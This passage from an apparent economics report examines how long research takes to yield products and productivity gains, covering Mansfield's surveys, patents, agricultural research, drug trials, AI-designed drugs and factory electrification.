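The American economist Edwin Mansfield measured the lag by surveying companies rather than using patents. *Academic research and industrial innovation* (Mansfield, 1991) covers a random sample of 76 large American firms in seven manufacturing industries, including drugs, chemicals, electrical equipment and information processing. Mansfield asked the firms which of their new products and processes from 1975 to 1985 they could not have developed without substantial delay had there been no recent academic research. About a tenth fell into this group, and for these the average time from the academic research to commercial launch was about seven years.

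Mansfield's *Academic research and industrial innovation* (1998) repeated his earlier study with 77 firms, covering 1986 to 1994. The share of products and processes that depended on academic research had grown, and AcaWiki's summary of the paper describes a significant fall in the lag between research and application.

Mansfield counted academic research as recent only if it came from the 15 years before the launch, so no lag in his survey could be longer than 15 years. If the lags were spread evenly between 0 and 15 years, their average would be 7.5, so an average of seven is close to what the cut-off alone would produce. Many launches could still have drawn on much older science. Mansfield knew of this objection, which came mainly from the drug industry, and wrote that he had chosen 15 years to be very conservative.

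The cut-off was reasonable for estimating the value of research, his main purpose. He noted that at an interest rate of 20 per cent, a dollar of benefits 20 years away is worth only about 3 cents today. Slow cases hardly affect a return at that rate, but they can greatly increase an average lag. The survey also relied on company executives' memory and judgement, and they may have recalled famous research more easily than obscure papers.

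Mansfield found a lag of seven years from research to finished product, while others found seven or more years from paper to patent alone. These figures cover different kinds of research. Mansfield's firms picked out research that had been essential, much of which they presumably followed closely, while patents also cite old background work. His cut-off also excluded the longest lags, which remain in the patent figures.

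### How many patents become products, and how soon

A large share of patents never lead to a product. *Inventors and invention processes in Europe* (Giuri et al., 2007), a survey of the inventors of about 9,000 European patents, found that roughly a third were not in use. Some owners held them to block competitors, and others left them idle. Roger Svensson's Swedish survey of patents owned by small firms and individual inventors found that about 60 per cent had reached the market. Both surveys may overstate how many patents are used, because inventors whose ideas succeeded may be more willing to reply.

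The time from patent to product is harder to measure, because companies don't have to report when they first use a patent. The product can even come before the patent. Apple began selling the iPhone in 2007, five years before it received the touch-screen patent described above. US law generally requires inventors to apply within a year of first putting an invention on sale, but the grant can come much later. A study that measures from the grant date may therefore find negative lags.

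Older studies timed famous inventions one by one. John Enos (1962) traced 46 of them from the original idea to first commercial use, which took about 11 years on average in petroleum refining and 14 in other industries. Like the medical histories, these studies include only inventions that succeeded. They may also overrepresent unusually hard inventions, since easy ones seldom become famous.

*Patents to Products* (Argente, Baslandze and colleagues, 2020) matched patents to consumer goods on a large scale by comparing the wording of patents with product descriptions, and used sales records to see what each company launched. Companies that filed patents went on to introduce more new products, but at least half of product innovation came from firms that never patented. Market leaders relied more on patents but launched new products at a lower rate, and their patents seemed to serve partly to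 keep competitors out.

Others use patent marking, the practice of telling customers which patents cover a product. Since 2011, US companies have been able to list the patents on a web page instead of printing their numbers on the product. These pages match patents to products exactly, but only for companies that choose to publish them, and the page's date may not be the launch date. Both methods work best for goods with clear labels. A company may use a patented step in a chemical plant for years without outsiders knowing.

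### What fills the time

Most university inventions are far from finished when companies license them, or pay for the right to use them. Jensen and Thursby (2001), in *Proofs and Prototypes for Sale*, surveyed 62 American universities about the inventions they licensed. Nearly half were no more than a proof of concept when licensed, and only 12 per cent were ready for commercial use. Most also needed further help from the inventor.

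The photocopier is a well-documented example of each delay. Chester Carlson made his first dry copy in 1938 and received his main patent in 1942. More than 20 companies turned him down before Battelle, a non-profit research institute, agreed in 1944 to develop the process. Haloid, a small maker of photographic paper, took a licence in 1947 and began selling an awkward manual machine in 1949. The first copier that office workers could use easily, the Xerox 914, appeared in 1959. It took Carlson 4 years to get a patent and 5 more to find a company to sell the invention, and it took another 12 years for the machine to become good enough to spread widely.

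Lack of finance can slow this work because lenders and investors cannot easily judge an invention without a prototype, which the inventor cannot build without money. In *Financing Innovation*, Sabrina Howell (2017) compared small energy firms that narrowly won a US government research grant with those that narrowly missed one. An early grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. She concluded that the grants helped mainly by paying for prototypes, which reduced investors' uncertainty about whether the technology worked. The study does not estimate how many years the grants saved, but it identifies a cause of delay that more scientific knowledge would not remove.

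Manufacturing brings problems that a prototype does not reveal, because a factory has to work continuously and make its product at a price customers will pay. In 1952, Alastair Pilkington had the idea of making flat glass by floating it on molten tin, and his company announced the process in 1959. In between, the company ran a full-scale plant for more than a year before it produced saleable glass.

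Sometimes an inventor must also wait for other technologies. Cao and colleagues argue that researchers in human-computer interaction often build on early components that are still too expensive, unreliable or power-hungry for a consumer product. Engineers built the first computer mouse in the 1960s, but it became common only in the 1990s, once personal computers with graphical screens had spread. The people researchers study may also not be the ones who buy the product. Hospital managers, for example, choose the software that nurses use, so a design that suits nurses must also appeal to managers.

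The human and direct routes share most of these steps, although an engineer who understands an invention may find out sooner why it fails at full scale.

### Lags estimated from productivity

Economists can also measure the lag without following any particular discovery. They compare research spending with later changes in productivity, the amount an industry produces from a given quantity of land, labour and other inputs. James Adams (1990) did this for American manufacturing and found that academic research took roughly 20 years to affect an industry's productivity.

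Agriculture has the best records for such work, because governments have paid for farm research since the nineteenth century. Alston, Pardey and colleagues (2010), in *Persistence Pays*, compared productivity in 48 US states from 1949 to 2002 with public spending on agricultural research going back to 1890. They assumed that productivity in a given year depends on a stock of knowledge *K*, which adds up research spending *R* from that year and the 50 before it:

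*K*(*t*) = *b*(0) × *R*(*t*) + *b*(1) × *R*(*t* − 1) + … + *b*(50) × *R*(*t* − 50)

Each weight *b*(*k*) is the share of the total effect that arrives *k* years after the spending, and the weights add up to 1. The researchers could not estimate 51 separate weights reliably, so they assumed a smooth curve that rises and then falls, and searched for the version that best fitted the productivity data. In their preferred version, *b*(*k*) is proportional to (*k* + 1)⁹ × 0.7ᵏ, which peaks 24 years after the spending. Less than 1 per cent of the effect arrives in the first ten years, and the average lag is about 27 years.

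Earlier studies had often assumed lags of 20 years or less. This assumption affects the estimated value of research, because a short lag attributes gains from much older work to recent spending. Using a longer lag, Alston and colleagues still found that a dollar of state research spending produced about 21 dollars of benefits within the state, or 32 including gains in other states. Because the benefits arrive so late, the return is only 9 or 10 per cent a year, well below most earlier estimates.

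These lags are longer than the patent and survey figures partly because they are measured from the spending, which comes years before a publication. Plant breeders may need a dozen growing seasons to produce a new variety, and they must then adapt it to local soils and climates. The lags end when productivity rises, which happens only as farmers adopt the variety. Biologists published the key work on hybrid maize before 1920, but American farmers planted hardly any until the 1930s, and hybrids didn't cover nearly the whole crop until about 1960.

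Farmers can benefit from research well before its effect peaks at 24 years. After 12 years, a single project might yield a useful variety that spreads over the next 15 and then loses value as pests adapt to it. Mansfield's seven-year lag ends with the first sale, whereas the agricultural curve covers the whole period in which research affects output. To compare the two fairly, one would have to add to Mansfield's figure the time before publication and the time the product takes to spread.

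The agricultural estimate is also uncertain, because research spending changes slowly from year to year. This makes it hard to tell from the productivity data whether a gain in 1990 came from money spent in 1960 or in 1970. Curves of different lengths can fit almost equally well, and other economists have used a maximum lag of 35 years instead of 50. Alston and colleagues tested shorter and longer versions and concluded that the lag was at least 35 years and probably nearer 50, but they had assumed the curve's smooth shape before looking for the best fit.

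## Clinical trials and approval

A company can sell most new products as soon as they work well enough to attract buyers. Before selling a new drug, it must persuade a regulator, such as the FDA, that the drug is safe and effective by testing it in animals and then in three phases of human trials. These tests make drug development unusually slow, and the company must apply for permission before the first human trial and again before the first sale.

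### Length and success rate of each stage

*Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports that, between 2011 and 2020, successful drugs took about 10.5 years from the start of phase I to approval. The table shows the time spent in each stage and the FDA's description of typical trial sizes. Its success rates cover the same decade and come from BIO, the American biotechnology trade association.

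| Stage | Main purpose | Typical size | Average length (years) | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Check safety and find a dose | 20 to 100 people | 2.3 | 52% |
| Phase II | Look for signs that the drug works | Up to several hundred patients | 3.6 | 29% |
| Phase III | Compare it with a placebo or another treatment | 300 to 3,000 patients | 3.3 | 58% |
| Review | Regulator examines the evidence | None | 1.3 | 91% |

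Multiplying the four shares gives a success rate of about 8 per cent from phase I to approval. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, a news report from October 2026, gives a rate of around 12 per cent and says it has changed little in decades. BIO's figure is lower partly because it counts each disease separately, so a drug that works in one disease and fails in three others counts as one success and three failures.

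The FDA's public guide gives different rates: 70 per cent of drugs move on from phase I, 33 per cent from phase II and 25 to 30 per cent from phase III. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) repeats them. Older FDA material used the same numbers for how many of an original 100 drugs were left after each phase. Under that interpretation, most drugs that enter phase III get through it, which fits BIO's data much better.

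These durations have replaced older ones from the economist Joseph DiMasi and his colleagues, who found that drugs that entered trials between 1983 and 1994 took an average of 7.5 years from first human trial to approval, and those that entered between 1995 and 2007 took 8.1 years.

The total of 10.5 years is probably too high for a typical drug, because it doesn't account for any overlap between phases. A study by Brown found a median of 8.3 years for innovative drugs. For drugs against rare diseases, typical phase I, II and III trials lasted 5.4, 5.4 and 2.7 years, or 13.5 in all. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives a typical time of only 7.2 years for all of clinical development, so many early trials must still have been running when later ones began.

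Figures for the preclinical stage, before any human trial, are less reliable. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, puts the conventional time from choosing a target to choosing a candidate molecule at three to four years. Animal safety tests follow, and most candidates never get past them. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* followed up 1,257 rodent studies of treatments for acute injuries and found evidence of later human trials for 20 per cent. Of the 83 drug therapies whose fate the researchers could classify, regulators had approved only three as new drugs for the injury studied. Acute injury may be an unusually hard field, so these rates may not apply to others.

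### What sets the length

Much of the time in preclinical work goes to repeated cycles of designing, making and testing molecules. The safety tests that follow have a minimum length because regulators generally expect animals to receive a drug for at least as long as the people in the planned trial will, up to six months for rodents and nine months for a larger species.

A single phase I trial takes only several months, according to the FDA, but the average drug spends 2.3 years in the phase. Doctors raise the dose in small steps and wait to check for side effects before each increase, and a drug usually needs several such trials. The company also has to analyse the results, plan the next trial and get approval from ethics committees.

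Waiting between trials probably matters even more in phase II, where most drugs fail. Few companies will pay for a large phase III trial before seeing the phase II results, and small ones may then have to raise the money. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* describes a trial for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, that tests several drugs at the same hospitals and combines phases II and III. Testing each drug takes about 3.1 years, compared with a typical 6.7 years when the two phases are run in sequence.

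The length of a phase III trial depends mainly on recruitment and follow-up. If a trial needs *n* patients, recruits *r* a month and follows each one for *f* months, it lasts about *n*/*r* + *f* months. A trial that recruits 600 patients at 25 a month and follows each for a year takes 36 months. Running the trial at more hospitals could double the recruitment rate and save 12 months, but it would not shorten the year of follow-up, which depends on how quickly the disease changes and how long side effects take to appear.

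Some trials run until enough patients have died or fallen ill, so they take longer when the disease is slow or rare. This helps explain why trial lengths vary widely even within one field. In *Comparative Assessment of Pivotal Trials*, the main trials behind approvals of innovative Chinese cancer drugs from 2016 to 2022 lasted a median of about 30 months, and the middle half ranged from 18 to 51 months.

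Review time depends on the regulator's workload and deadlines. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application within about a year and a priority application within about eight months. A refusal can add years if the company has to run another trial.

*An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* reports that cancer drugs developed for patients with a particular biological marker spent a median of 4.9 years in clinical development, compared with 7.8 years for other cancer drugs. But regulatory review took about six months for both groups.

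### The COVID-19 vaccines

The fastest well-documented case is that of the first COVID-19 vaccines, which the United States authorised for emergency use 11 months after the virus's genome was published.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese researchers publish the genome |
| 13 January | Moderna and US government scientists choose the sequence for their vaccine |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine |
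| 23 April | BioNTech, Pfizer's German partner, begins human trials |
| 27 July | Moderna begins phase III, and Pfizer and BioNTech begin a combined phase II and III trial |
| 9 November | Pfizer and BioNTech announce their first results on efficacy |
| 20 November | They apply to the FDA |
| 2 December | Britain authorises their vaccine for emergency use |
| 11 December | The FDA authorises it, and Moderna's a week later |

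The companies ran the usual human trials but overlapped them. Moderna began phase II in late May while it was still following its phase I volunteers. Both vaccines went into production before anyone knew whether they worked. In July the US government agreed to pay nearly 2 billion dollars for 100 million doses of the Pfizer vaccine if the FDA authorised it. These steps saved time but put money at risk, since doses of a failed vaccine would have been worthless.

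Pfizer and BioNTech recruited about 44,000 people for their COVID-19 vaccine trial in less than four months. The high rate of infection during the pandemic also shortened the wait for results, because the trial ran until enough participants had caught the disease. The final analysis included 170 cases, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group, which indicated an efficacy of about 95 per cent. If infections had been a tenth as common, the trial would have needed far more people or time.

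Safety follow-up could not be sped up. The FDA wanted half of the participants to have had at least two months of follow-up after their last dose, and Pfizer and BioNTech applied as soon as they reached that point. The FDA decided three weeks later. Full approval required longer follow-up and came in August 2021.

Scientists had already done much of the slow research. Those studying SARS and MERS, two related diseases, had identified the spike protein on the virus's surface as the part a vaccine should imitate. In 2017 researchers working on MERS published a way to hold that protein in the right shape, and both vaccines used this method. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown in 2005 how to alter RNA, the molecule that carries the vaccine's instructions, so that it provoked less inflammation. A drug that the FDA approved in 2018 already used fatty particles to carry RNA into cells.

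The lag is therefore 15 years if counted from Karikó and Weissman's paper. In a 2020 paper listed in Brunel University's *Time lags in the translation of medical research*, Hanney and colleagues ask why a COVID-19 vaccine might take 17 months rather than 17 years. The first vaccines took less than 17 months, but only if counted from the publication of the virus's genome. A published genome does not guarantee a vaccine. Scientists have had the HIV genome since 1985 and still have no vaccine against the virus.

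### How far AI-designed drugs have come

By late 2026, no regulator had fully approved a drug that is clearly the product of AI, though many were in trials. CNA's *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic, says AI is shrinking drug discovery* reports that researchers counted 129 candidates from 69 companies in March 2026, up from about 117 candidates eight months earlier. Most were in early trials. Isomorphic Labs, the best-funded company in the field and owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had raised at least $7.7 billion by November without testing a drug in people, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight*.

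Rentosertib is the best example of AI's part in discovery. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and kills half of patients within three to four years. Insilico Medicine used AI to identify a protein called TNIK as the target and then to generate a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to get from the discovery of the target to the choice of a candidate. Insilico has put the time from target to first phase I trial at under 30 months.

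After a phase I trial in 78 healthy volunteers, the company ran a phase IIa trial, a small early test of efficacy, in China. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that doctors randomly assigned 71 patients to four groups of about equal size. For 12 weeks, alongside their usual medicines, patients took either a placebo or the drug at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. The trial's main aim was to check safety. Rare side effects included liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium.

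The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that it rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the group on 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group. This is promising, but with about 18 patients in each group, a few unusual cases could change the averages considerably. Twelve weeks is also too short to tell whether patients live longer. The researchers called for larger and longer trials.

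Insilico began phase III in September 2026. At 47 Chinese centres, 320 patients will each take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start if all goes well. The trial registry lists October 2029 for the main results, more than three years after the first dose, so approval in three years already looks unlikely. Each patient is treated for only 12 of those 37 months, and recruitment probably takes most of the rest.

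If Insilico identified the target in 2019, as its account implies, approval in 2030 would mean a total lag of about 11 years. A conventional search for the molecule might have extended it to 13.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is much closer to the market. The biotechnology company Nimbus identified the drug in 2020, and the drug company Takeda bought the drug in 2022. Takeda (2026) reported that in two phase III trials with a total of 1,801 patients, about 70 per cent of those on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11 to 13 per cent on placebo and about 30 per cent on an existing pill. The FDA accepted zasocitinib for priority review in September 2026 and is due to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

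The drug would have taken about seven years to go from molecule to decision, but AI was only partly responsible for that speed. Nimbus used both machine learning and physics-based simulation to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and the drug's target was already well known. According to AIAIAI.FYI, Nimbus's head of research does not want to call it the first AI drug. Psoriasis trials can also be fast because doctors can see within weeks whether a patient's skin has cleared.

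AI-designed drugs seem to succeed more often in phase I trials than drugs have historically. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports a success rate of nearly 90 per cent, compared with a historical 40 to 65 per cent. For phase II, it reports about 40 per cent, which it describes as no better than the historical average. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports a similar phase II rate of 45 per cent, but this looks like a clear improvement because the article compares it with an industry rate of 29 per cent.

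The two sources therefore disagree mostly about how well ordinary drugs do. Both comparisons cover few drugs, and many AI programmes aim at well-studied targets, where safety problems are less likely anyway. There have also been failures, such as Verge Genomics' drug for ALS, which had a target identified by AI and did not get past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

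### Which stages AI has shortened

Companies report that AI saves the most time before human trials begin. Novartis told CNA that its average time from starting a project to having a drug candidate had fallen from three years to 18 to 24 months. Novo Nordisk said it now needs three cycles of designing, making and testing molecules instead of about eight, and each takes four weeks instead of eight. If the cycles run one after another, that cuts about 64 weeks to 12. These are the companies' own figures, and neither company has published a comparison with similar projects that did not use AI.

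Fewer examples come from the clinical stages. Sanofi said AI saved it at least a year on an asthma drug by helping it skip a dose-finding study. Other developers hope to avoid running trials that would fail by simulating them first, which takes a month or less. BioinvestGPT, a Danish start-up, sent Reuters its predictions for several large trials in advance and was right about five of the first six. Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in nine, so the record is encouraging but short.

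Designing a drug with AI has not yet shortened its trial. Patients still have to enrol, take the drug and wait for an effect. Waqas Haque, a cancer doctor who helped count the 129 candidates, told CNA that he did not expect AI drugs to win approval any quicker, because human trials and regulators remain the bottleneck. Investment in AI has not focused on trials either. According to a McKinsey report cited by KSL, most of it goes to tasks AI already does well, such as designing molecules.

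The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI covers uses that affect regulatory decisions but not early discovery, Singh notes. A company can therefore use AI to find a drug candidate without explaining to the FDA how the model chose it, but the candidate still faces the same trials as any other.

### How long trials steer research away from slow diseases

Long trials also influence which drugs companies develop. In 2015 the economists Budish, Roin and Williams argued in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?* that companies neglect treatments that take many years to test, and they used cancer to check this. Patients with advanced cancer often die within a year or two, so a trial can soon show whether a drug prolongs life, whereas patients with early cancer may live for decades. In two prostate cancer trials published in 2011, the median follow-up was 12.8 months for men whose cancer had spread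 and 9.1 years for men with localised tumours.

One cause is the patent system. A patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before human trials start, so each year of testing leaves one year less to sell the drug without competition. A drug that needs 8 years of trials and review has about 12 years of protected sales, and one that needs 18 has 2. American law can extend a patent by up to five years, but to no more than 14 years after approval. With the extension, the first drug gets 14 years and the second gets 7, even if the second would help more people. The other cause Budish and colleagues propose is short-termism, meaning that managers and investors value distant profits less than society would.

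"Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research? Evidence from Cancer Clinical Trials" (2015) found much more private research on cancers with short survival times. This alone does not show that patents discourage companies from running long trials, because the sickest patients also have the greatest need. But the pattern was weaker in publicly funded trials, which do not depend on patents. It was also weaker for blood cancers, where regulators had long accepted changes in the blood as evidence that a drug works, so companies did not have to wait to see whether patients lived longer. All six cancer-prevention drugs that the FDA had approved relied either on such early measures or on publicly funded trials.

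Budish and colleagues estimated that American patients diagnosed with cancer in a single year lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research. The number is uncertain because it depends on how well drugs that nobody developed would have worked. The direction of the effect is more certain, and it implies that published trial durations, which include only drugs that companies thought worth testing, probably understate how long it takes to test drugs for slow diseases.

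Possible remedies include public subsidies, changes to patents and wider use of early measures such as tumour shrinkage. Early measures save the most time but can mislead, because a drug may shrink tumours without helping patients live longer. In November 2026 the FDA rejected ivonescimab, a lung cancer drug from Summit Therapeutics, because its phase III trial had not shown longer survival.

### Attempts to shorten trials and review

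The FDA has several programmes for promising drugs. Accelerated approval, which relies on early measures of a drug's effect, is associated with about three years less clinical development. Breakthrough status, which brings closer advice from the agency, is associated with about 1.3 years less. In *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs*, rare-disease drugs with breakthrough or fast-track status took a median of 7.2 years from first trial to marketing application, compared with 8.2 years for those without. The programmes may not account for all of the difference, because the FDA gives these designations to drugs that already look effective, and such drugs might have moved faster anyway.

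Around the start of October 2026, US health regulators announced initiatives to speed up trials. KSL reported that, according to a federal official, these might also allow the use of predictive AI in clinical development. It is too early to say how much time the initiatives will save. The FDA's national priority vouchers, introduced in 2025, promised some companies a decision within one or two months, but in November 2026 BioSpace cited media reports that the programme might be winding down.

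Instant review would shorten the 10.5-year average by only 1.3 years, whereas the combined ALS trial takes about 3.6 years less than phases II and III run in sequence.

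## Electrification and the slow gain in productivity

Many technologies do little for their buyers until the buyers reorganise their work. The best-studied example is the electrification of American factories. The economic historian Paul David used it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had so far added so little to economic growth.

Economists called this puzzle the productivity paradox. In the United States, total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) grew by 1.45 per cent a year from 1929 to 1966. From 1966 to 1989, as computers spread through American companies, it grew by 0.04 per cent a year. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied that people in 1900 could have said the same of the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity.

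### Forty years to half of factory power

David counted from the first central power stations, which he dated to 1881. In 1899 electricity lit only 3 per cent of American homes and supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery. By his estimate, both shares took roughly another two decades to reach 50 per cent.

Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) dates Edison's first sale of power to 1882 but supports the factory figures, giving almost the same shares. The table shows these shares alongside his productivity indexes for American manufacturing (1879 = 100).

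| Year | Electric share of power for factory machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Electric motors supplied half of factory power by 1919, 37 or 38 years after the first power stations opened. Output per hour rose by about 14 per cent from 1899 to 1909, 12 per cent from 1909 to 1919 and 72 per cent from 1919 to 1929. In 1929 American factories produced 64 per cent more than in 1919, with 5 per cent fewer hours of work and only 8 per cent more capital.

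*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so the cause was probably common to most factories. Output per hour had also grown slowly before the First World War, by 1.5 per cent a year from 1899 to 1914, so the war does not explain the jump.

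Part of the delay is simple arithmetic. Suppose a new method halves the cost of production and spreads along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If a share *d* of output already comes from the new method, the average cost is 1 − 0.5*d*, and productivity grows in proportion to

*d* × (1 − *d*) / (1 − 0.5*d*)

This peaks at *d* = 59 per cent, where it is about seven times as large as at 5 per cent. David later cited a similar general result, that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after passing the halfway mark.

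But the arithmetic cannot explain the 1920s. The electric share rose by 28 percentage points from 1909 to 1919 and by 25 points in the next decade. On the formula's assumptions, productivity should have risen by about 20 per cent in each decade, but nearly all of the gain came in the second. The difference must have come from how factories used their motors, or from something else that changed at the same time.

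### From one engine to one motor per machine

In a steam factory, a single engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, no matter how few machines were running, and used between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. A breakdown in the engine or a main shaft could stop a whole room, or the whole factory.

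The first factories to electrify often replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement turned the shafting for 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but its machinery worked as before.

In the 1890s some manufacturers moved to group drive. They divided the long shafts into short ones, each with its own motor and group of machines, so that one department could stop while the others ran. The General Electric plant in Schenectady had 43 motors for about a mile of shafting. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but energy made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so the saving was at best 0.75 per cent of total cost. Wengenroth (1993) similarly argues in *How They Won the Market Electric Motors in Competition with Steam Engines* that motor makers could hardly compete with steam on energy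 costs, so they had to offer something that steam could not easily do.

Electrification turned out to give manufacturers freedom to arrange their factories. With unit drive, each machine had its own motor and the overhead shafts disappeared. Manufacturers could place machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled shorter distances. Overhead cranes could reach any part of the floor. Roofs and walls no longer had to carry heavy shafting, so companies could put up lighter, single-storey buildings. A failed motor stopped only one machine. The US Government Printing Office fitted in forty more presses without enlarging its building.

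Unit drive needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, and it usually cost somewhat more to install. In the 1890s most engineers advised against it for all but the largest machines.

In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output in their plants often rose by 20 or 30 per cent or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These reports came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, so the typical gain was probably smaller. Still, they suggest that some factories were benefiting from electrification about 20 years after the first power stations, and that the next 20 years were mostly spent spreading the gains to other factories.

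Nobody counted how many factories used each system. Devine inferred from engineering debates, textbooks and the growth of the utilities that unit drive became the usual method only after the First World War. The evidence from industry statistics is also indirect. Industries that electrified more in the 1920s tended to gain more output per unit of capital, and David found a strong association between the productivity surge and the spread of motors that drove tools and machines directly.

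### Why most factories waited

Most manufacturers already owned a working plant. Replacing it early rarely paid, so many added motors to the old shafts and put off the new layout until they needed a new building. Many had that opportunity in the 1920s, when investment was strong. Some never changed their layout, and one shoe factory in Maine still drove its line shafts with electric motors in 1962.

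Power also had to become cheap and widely available. In 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 64 per cent of their motor capacity. By 1919 they bought the electricity for 57 per cent of it from utilities, which had installed large steam turbines and joined small local systems into regional ones. State regulation helped by freeing the utilities from town and city governments. The real price of electricity fell by only 1.3 per cent a year from 1892 to 1902, then by 6.8 per cent a year over the next decade and 10 per cent a year from 1912 to 1920.

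The machines also had to change, because toolmakers had designed them for belts and pulleys. By 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their models for unit drive. A 1928 textbook described building the motor into the tool as only a trend.

Engineers had to learn whether group or unit drive suited a given factory, and they disagreed for thirty years. As late as 1926, a General Electric specialist thought it difficult to choose between them without knowing all the operating conditions. Few manufacturers could make that judgement alone. From 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent them motors and did the engineering and installation work free, using its engineers to sell the service.

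The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s the real hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had more reason to save labour and to keep reliable staff. David and Wright argue that the surge in productivity came from these changes in the labour market together with electrification.

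Britain offers a partial check. Parliament set up a national electricity board in 1926, and engineers built most of the grid between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s British factories were about as electrified as American ones. They caught up quickly because they could copy a finished technology and avoid the American mistakes. Productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6 per cent a year before 1914 to 1.9 per cent from 1924 to 1937, still far below the American rate in the 1920s.

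David and Wright attributed part of the gap to schooling. American high schools were producing workers who could read, calculate and pick up new routines, while British apprenticeships declined without an adequate replacement. A shorter lag in adoption therefore did not bring an equally large gain. The American figure was exceptional even for the United States, where growth fell back to about 2 per cent a year from 1929 to 1937.

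### The argument over computers

Critics of David's parallel said that computers had spread much faster than electric motors, and they had, by the simplest measure. The electric share of factory power took 25 years to rise from about 0.5 to 38 per cent, while the computer share of the services that American businesses get from their equipment made the same rise in 18 years, from 1979 to 1997.

David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, answered that the better comparison was with the motors that drove individual tools and machines. Their capacity, relative to all factory power, grew by 26.2 per cent a year from 1899 to 1914, almost the same as the 26.4 per cent a year for computers. The match is weaker than it looks, because David's data on computers stopped in 1992, when their share was 18.4 per cent, and he extrapolated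 the figure for 1997. From 1979 to 1992 the share grew by about 31 per cent a year, so the critics were partly right.

Jack Triplett, an economist who specialised in measuring prices, objected that computers had also become cheaper much faster than electricity. David cited estimates that the price of computer services fell by 7.9 per cent a year from 1987 to 1993, against 7.0 per cent a year for electricity from 1899 to 1948. He conceded that these periods were hardly comparable and chose 1892 to 1902 as an equally early period for electricity, when its price fell by 1.3 per cent a year. That comparison supports Triplett's objection, at least for the early years. David's stronger reply was that the price of power had never been the main obstacle, because the pace of electrification depended on how hard it was to change everything else in the factory.

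His account of office computers is similar. In the 1980s companies connected personal computers to their existing mainframes and often used them as little more than terminals, much as factories had once attached motors to old shafts. The new machines made documents look better and added tasks, but did little to change how groups worked together.

Other economists attributed the slowdown to poor measurement. Output is hard to measure in services such as finance, and these had become a larger part of the economy. David calculated that this shift could explain at most 12 per cent of the slowdown. He gave more weight to the problem of measuring new products. Price indexes tend to include them only after their prices have fallen a long way, and so understate the growth of output. He thought a new general-purpose technology would tend to produce poor measurement, exaggerated hopes and a slow transition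 together.

David also insisted that the parallel could show only that 1990 was too early to be disappointed in computers, not that a surge in productivity was bound to follow, or when. American productivity growth did pick up in the second half of the 1990s but slowed again in the mid-2000s, whereas the fast growth that David and Wright trace back to the 1920s lasted into the 1970s.

### The productivity J-curve

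In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued that a useful technology can make productivity look worse at first. A company that adopts one also has to train staff, redesign jobs and rewrite procedures. National statistics count the hours spent on this as an input but mostly do not count the resulting know-how as an output.

Suppose a company has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and reorganise the company around a new technology. From the third year all 100 make goods again, and the better organisation raises output to 105. In the last column, each worker who reorganises adds one unit of know-how a year to output. In later years, the resulting 20 units count as capital that should earn an ordinary return of 15 per cent, or 3 units a year.

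| Year | Goods | New know-how | Measured productivity | Productivity with know-how counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 onwards | 105 | 0 | 1.05 | 1.02 |

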